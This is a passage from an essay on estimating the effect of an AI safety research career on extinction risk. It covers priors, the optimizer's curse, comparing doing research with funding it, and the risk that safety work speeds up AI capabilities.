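The adjustment is less severe if errors multiply, as they do when an estimate is the product of several rough guesses. Karnofsky notes that his method also works on logarithms but doesn't go through that case. Suppose the engineer's prior is centred on 0.01 microdooms, her estimate is 0.29, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. After the adjustment, the central value is about 0.05, but the expected value is about 0.2 because a small chance of a very large contribution raises the average. With errors of this kind, a larger estimate always gives a larger answer, so the shape of the uncertainty matters as much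 as the decision to use a prior.

Both adjusted figures also depend on the prior, and would be ten times smaller if it were centred on 0.0001 microdooms. Karnofsky accepts that it isn't clear which comparison group the prior should be based on, even for ordinary charities. An engineer could compare her career with careers in general, research careers or attempts to prevent a disaster, and nobody has measured the typical effect of any of these on extinction risk.

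Experience gives some reason to be sceptical of such estimates. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes serious faults the charity found in a leading source of figures on how much good aid does per dollar. Checking can also raise a figure, as when correcting Hazem's risk estimate increased the result 33-fold. But anyone who compares many careers and chooses the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate was too high. Informal comparisons are also subject to this "optimizer's curse", as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out.

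So 0.29 microdooms is probably too high as an expected value, though perhaps not by much. The estimate is a poor reason to give up an option whose benefits are well measured.

### When ratios are enough

Many career decisions require only a comparison between options. If the engineer is choosing between two technical safety posts with the same deadline, the research stock and the risk reduction per doubling are the same for both and cancel out, so she needs only the ratio of the researcher-years she would add in each. A sceptical prior about the whole field lowers the estimates for both posts in much the same way, so it rarely changes which post is better.

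She can also use the ratios to choose between doing safety research and funding it. Suppose grants of $80,000 a year go to junior researchers who each produce 0.6 researcher-years per year and would otherwise do no safety work. Replacing the 0.8 researcher-years she adds would then take about $107,000, or about $21,000 a year for five years. If half of the grants go to people who would have found other funding, the amount rises to about $43,000 a year. An engineer who could earn much more outside the field might therefore do more good by donating.

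This figure is very different from $5 million a year because it compares research with safety funding instead of GiveWell's charities. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. One reader, Stephen McAleese, first took Hazem's result as a reason to prefer research over donating to the field, until someone pointed out that the comparison was with GiveWell's charities.

Comparing safety with a different cause requires an absolute estimate. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* offers a simple test. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future, so someone whose chance of averting catastrophe is much lower than 1 in 10 billion should probably look for other work. At 0.29 microdooms, the engineer's chance is nearly 3,000 times that. But the test only compares her with an equal share of humanity's influence, and she may have other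 options that also pass it easily. Michael Dickens suggested to Hazem that work on other threats to the long-term future would be a more useful comparison. Hazem thought the same calculator could cover pandemics and nuclear war, and would act only on a difference of about fivefold or more.

### Safety research that does harm

None of these ratios help if the work makes a catastrophe more likely. Dickens considers this possibility the biggest omission from Hazem's model. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, commented that the difficult part is making the effect positive at all. In his view, even worthless work does harm by taking up attention, and people who exaggerate their results add to false hope.

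Some calculators exclude part of this harm by assumption. The one described in *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* assumes that progress on safety and progress on AGI are independent.

By the earlier rule for delays, a very small acceleration would cancel the engineer's contribution. With a stock of 20,000 growing by 21% a year, about 3,800 people will be working when the deadline comes. If her five years of work bring dangerous AI forward by two hours, the field loses slightly more than the 0.8 researcher-years she adds, so she has done more harm than good.

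Ordinary side effects are probably smaller than that. Suppose all her work contributed as much to building more capable AI as the work of one developer among 30,000. After allowing for her productivity and for replacement, she would bring the deadline forward by about 16 minutes, which would cancel a seventh of the benefit. The larger danger is a rare result that makes a new kind of product possible. A 1-in-400 chance of bringing the deadline forward by a month would cancel the whole benefit.

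Safety research can also affect which systems companies release. A company might hold back a model that often fails in obvious ways, but deploy it once researchers have fixed those failures. Each improvement still reduces the harm if serious failures appear gradually. But if a model seems safe until it suddenly fails, fixing the obvious failures may make it profitable to release without making it less dangerous.

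One reply is that companies would do the commercially useful research anyway. If so, an extra researcher in that area does little harm but also little good. Research with no immediate commercial use, such as theory or tests for dangerous behaviour, is less likely to speed up products or to happen without her. A less convincing reply is that people should continue while they are unsure, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A field full of people with salaries and reputations may be very hard to stop.

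To deal with the problem, Hazem proposed assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The average effect is still an 8% reduction, so this barely changes the estimate. But the result is sensitive to both the chance of harm and its size. With a 30% chance of harm, and harm twice as large as the benefit, the average reduction falls to 1%, a tenth of the original effect.

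Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed to the default settings that Rethink Priorities uses for a small project on AI misalignment. Under those settings, the project has a 3.6% chance of having any effect, and any effect it has is 30% likely to be bad. That gives it about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

Dickens doubted that adjusting the inputs was right. He would advise people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past safety work has done harm and how theirs will avoid it. The engineer would have to ask whether the company would use her results to make its models safer at their present level of ability, or to release more capable models sooner.
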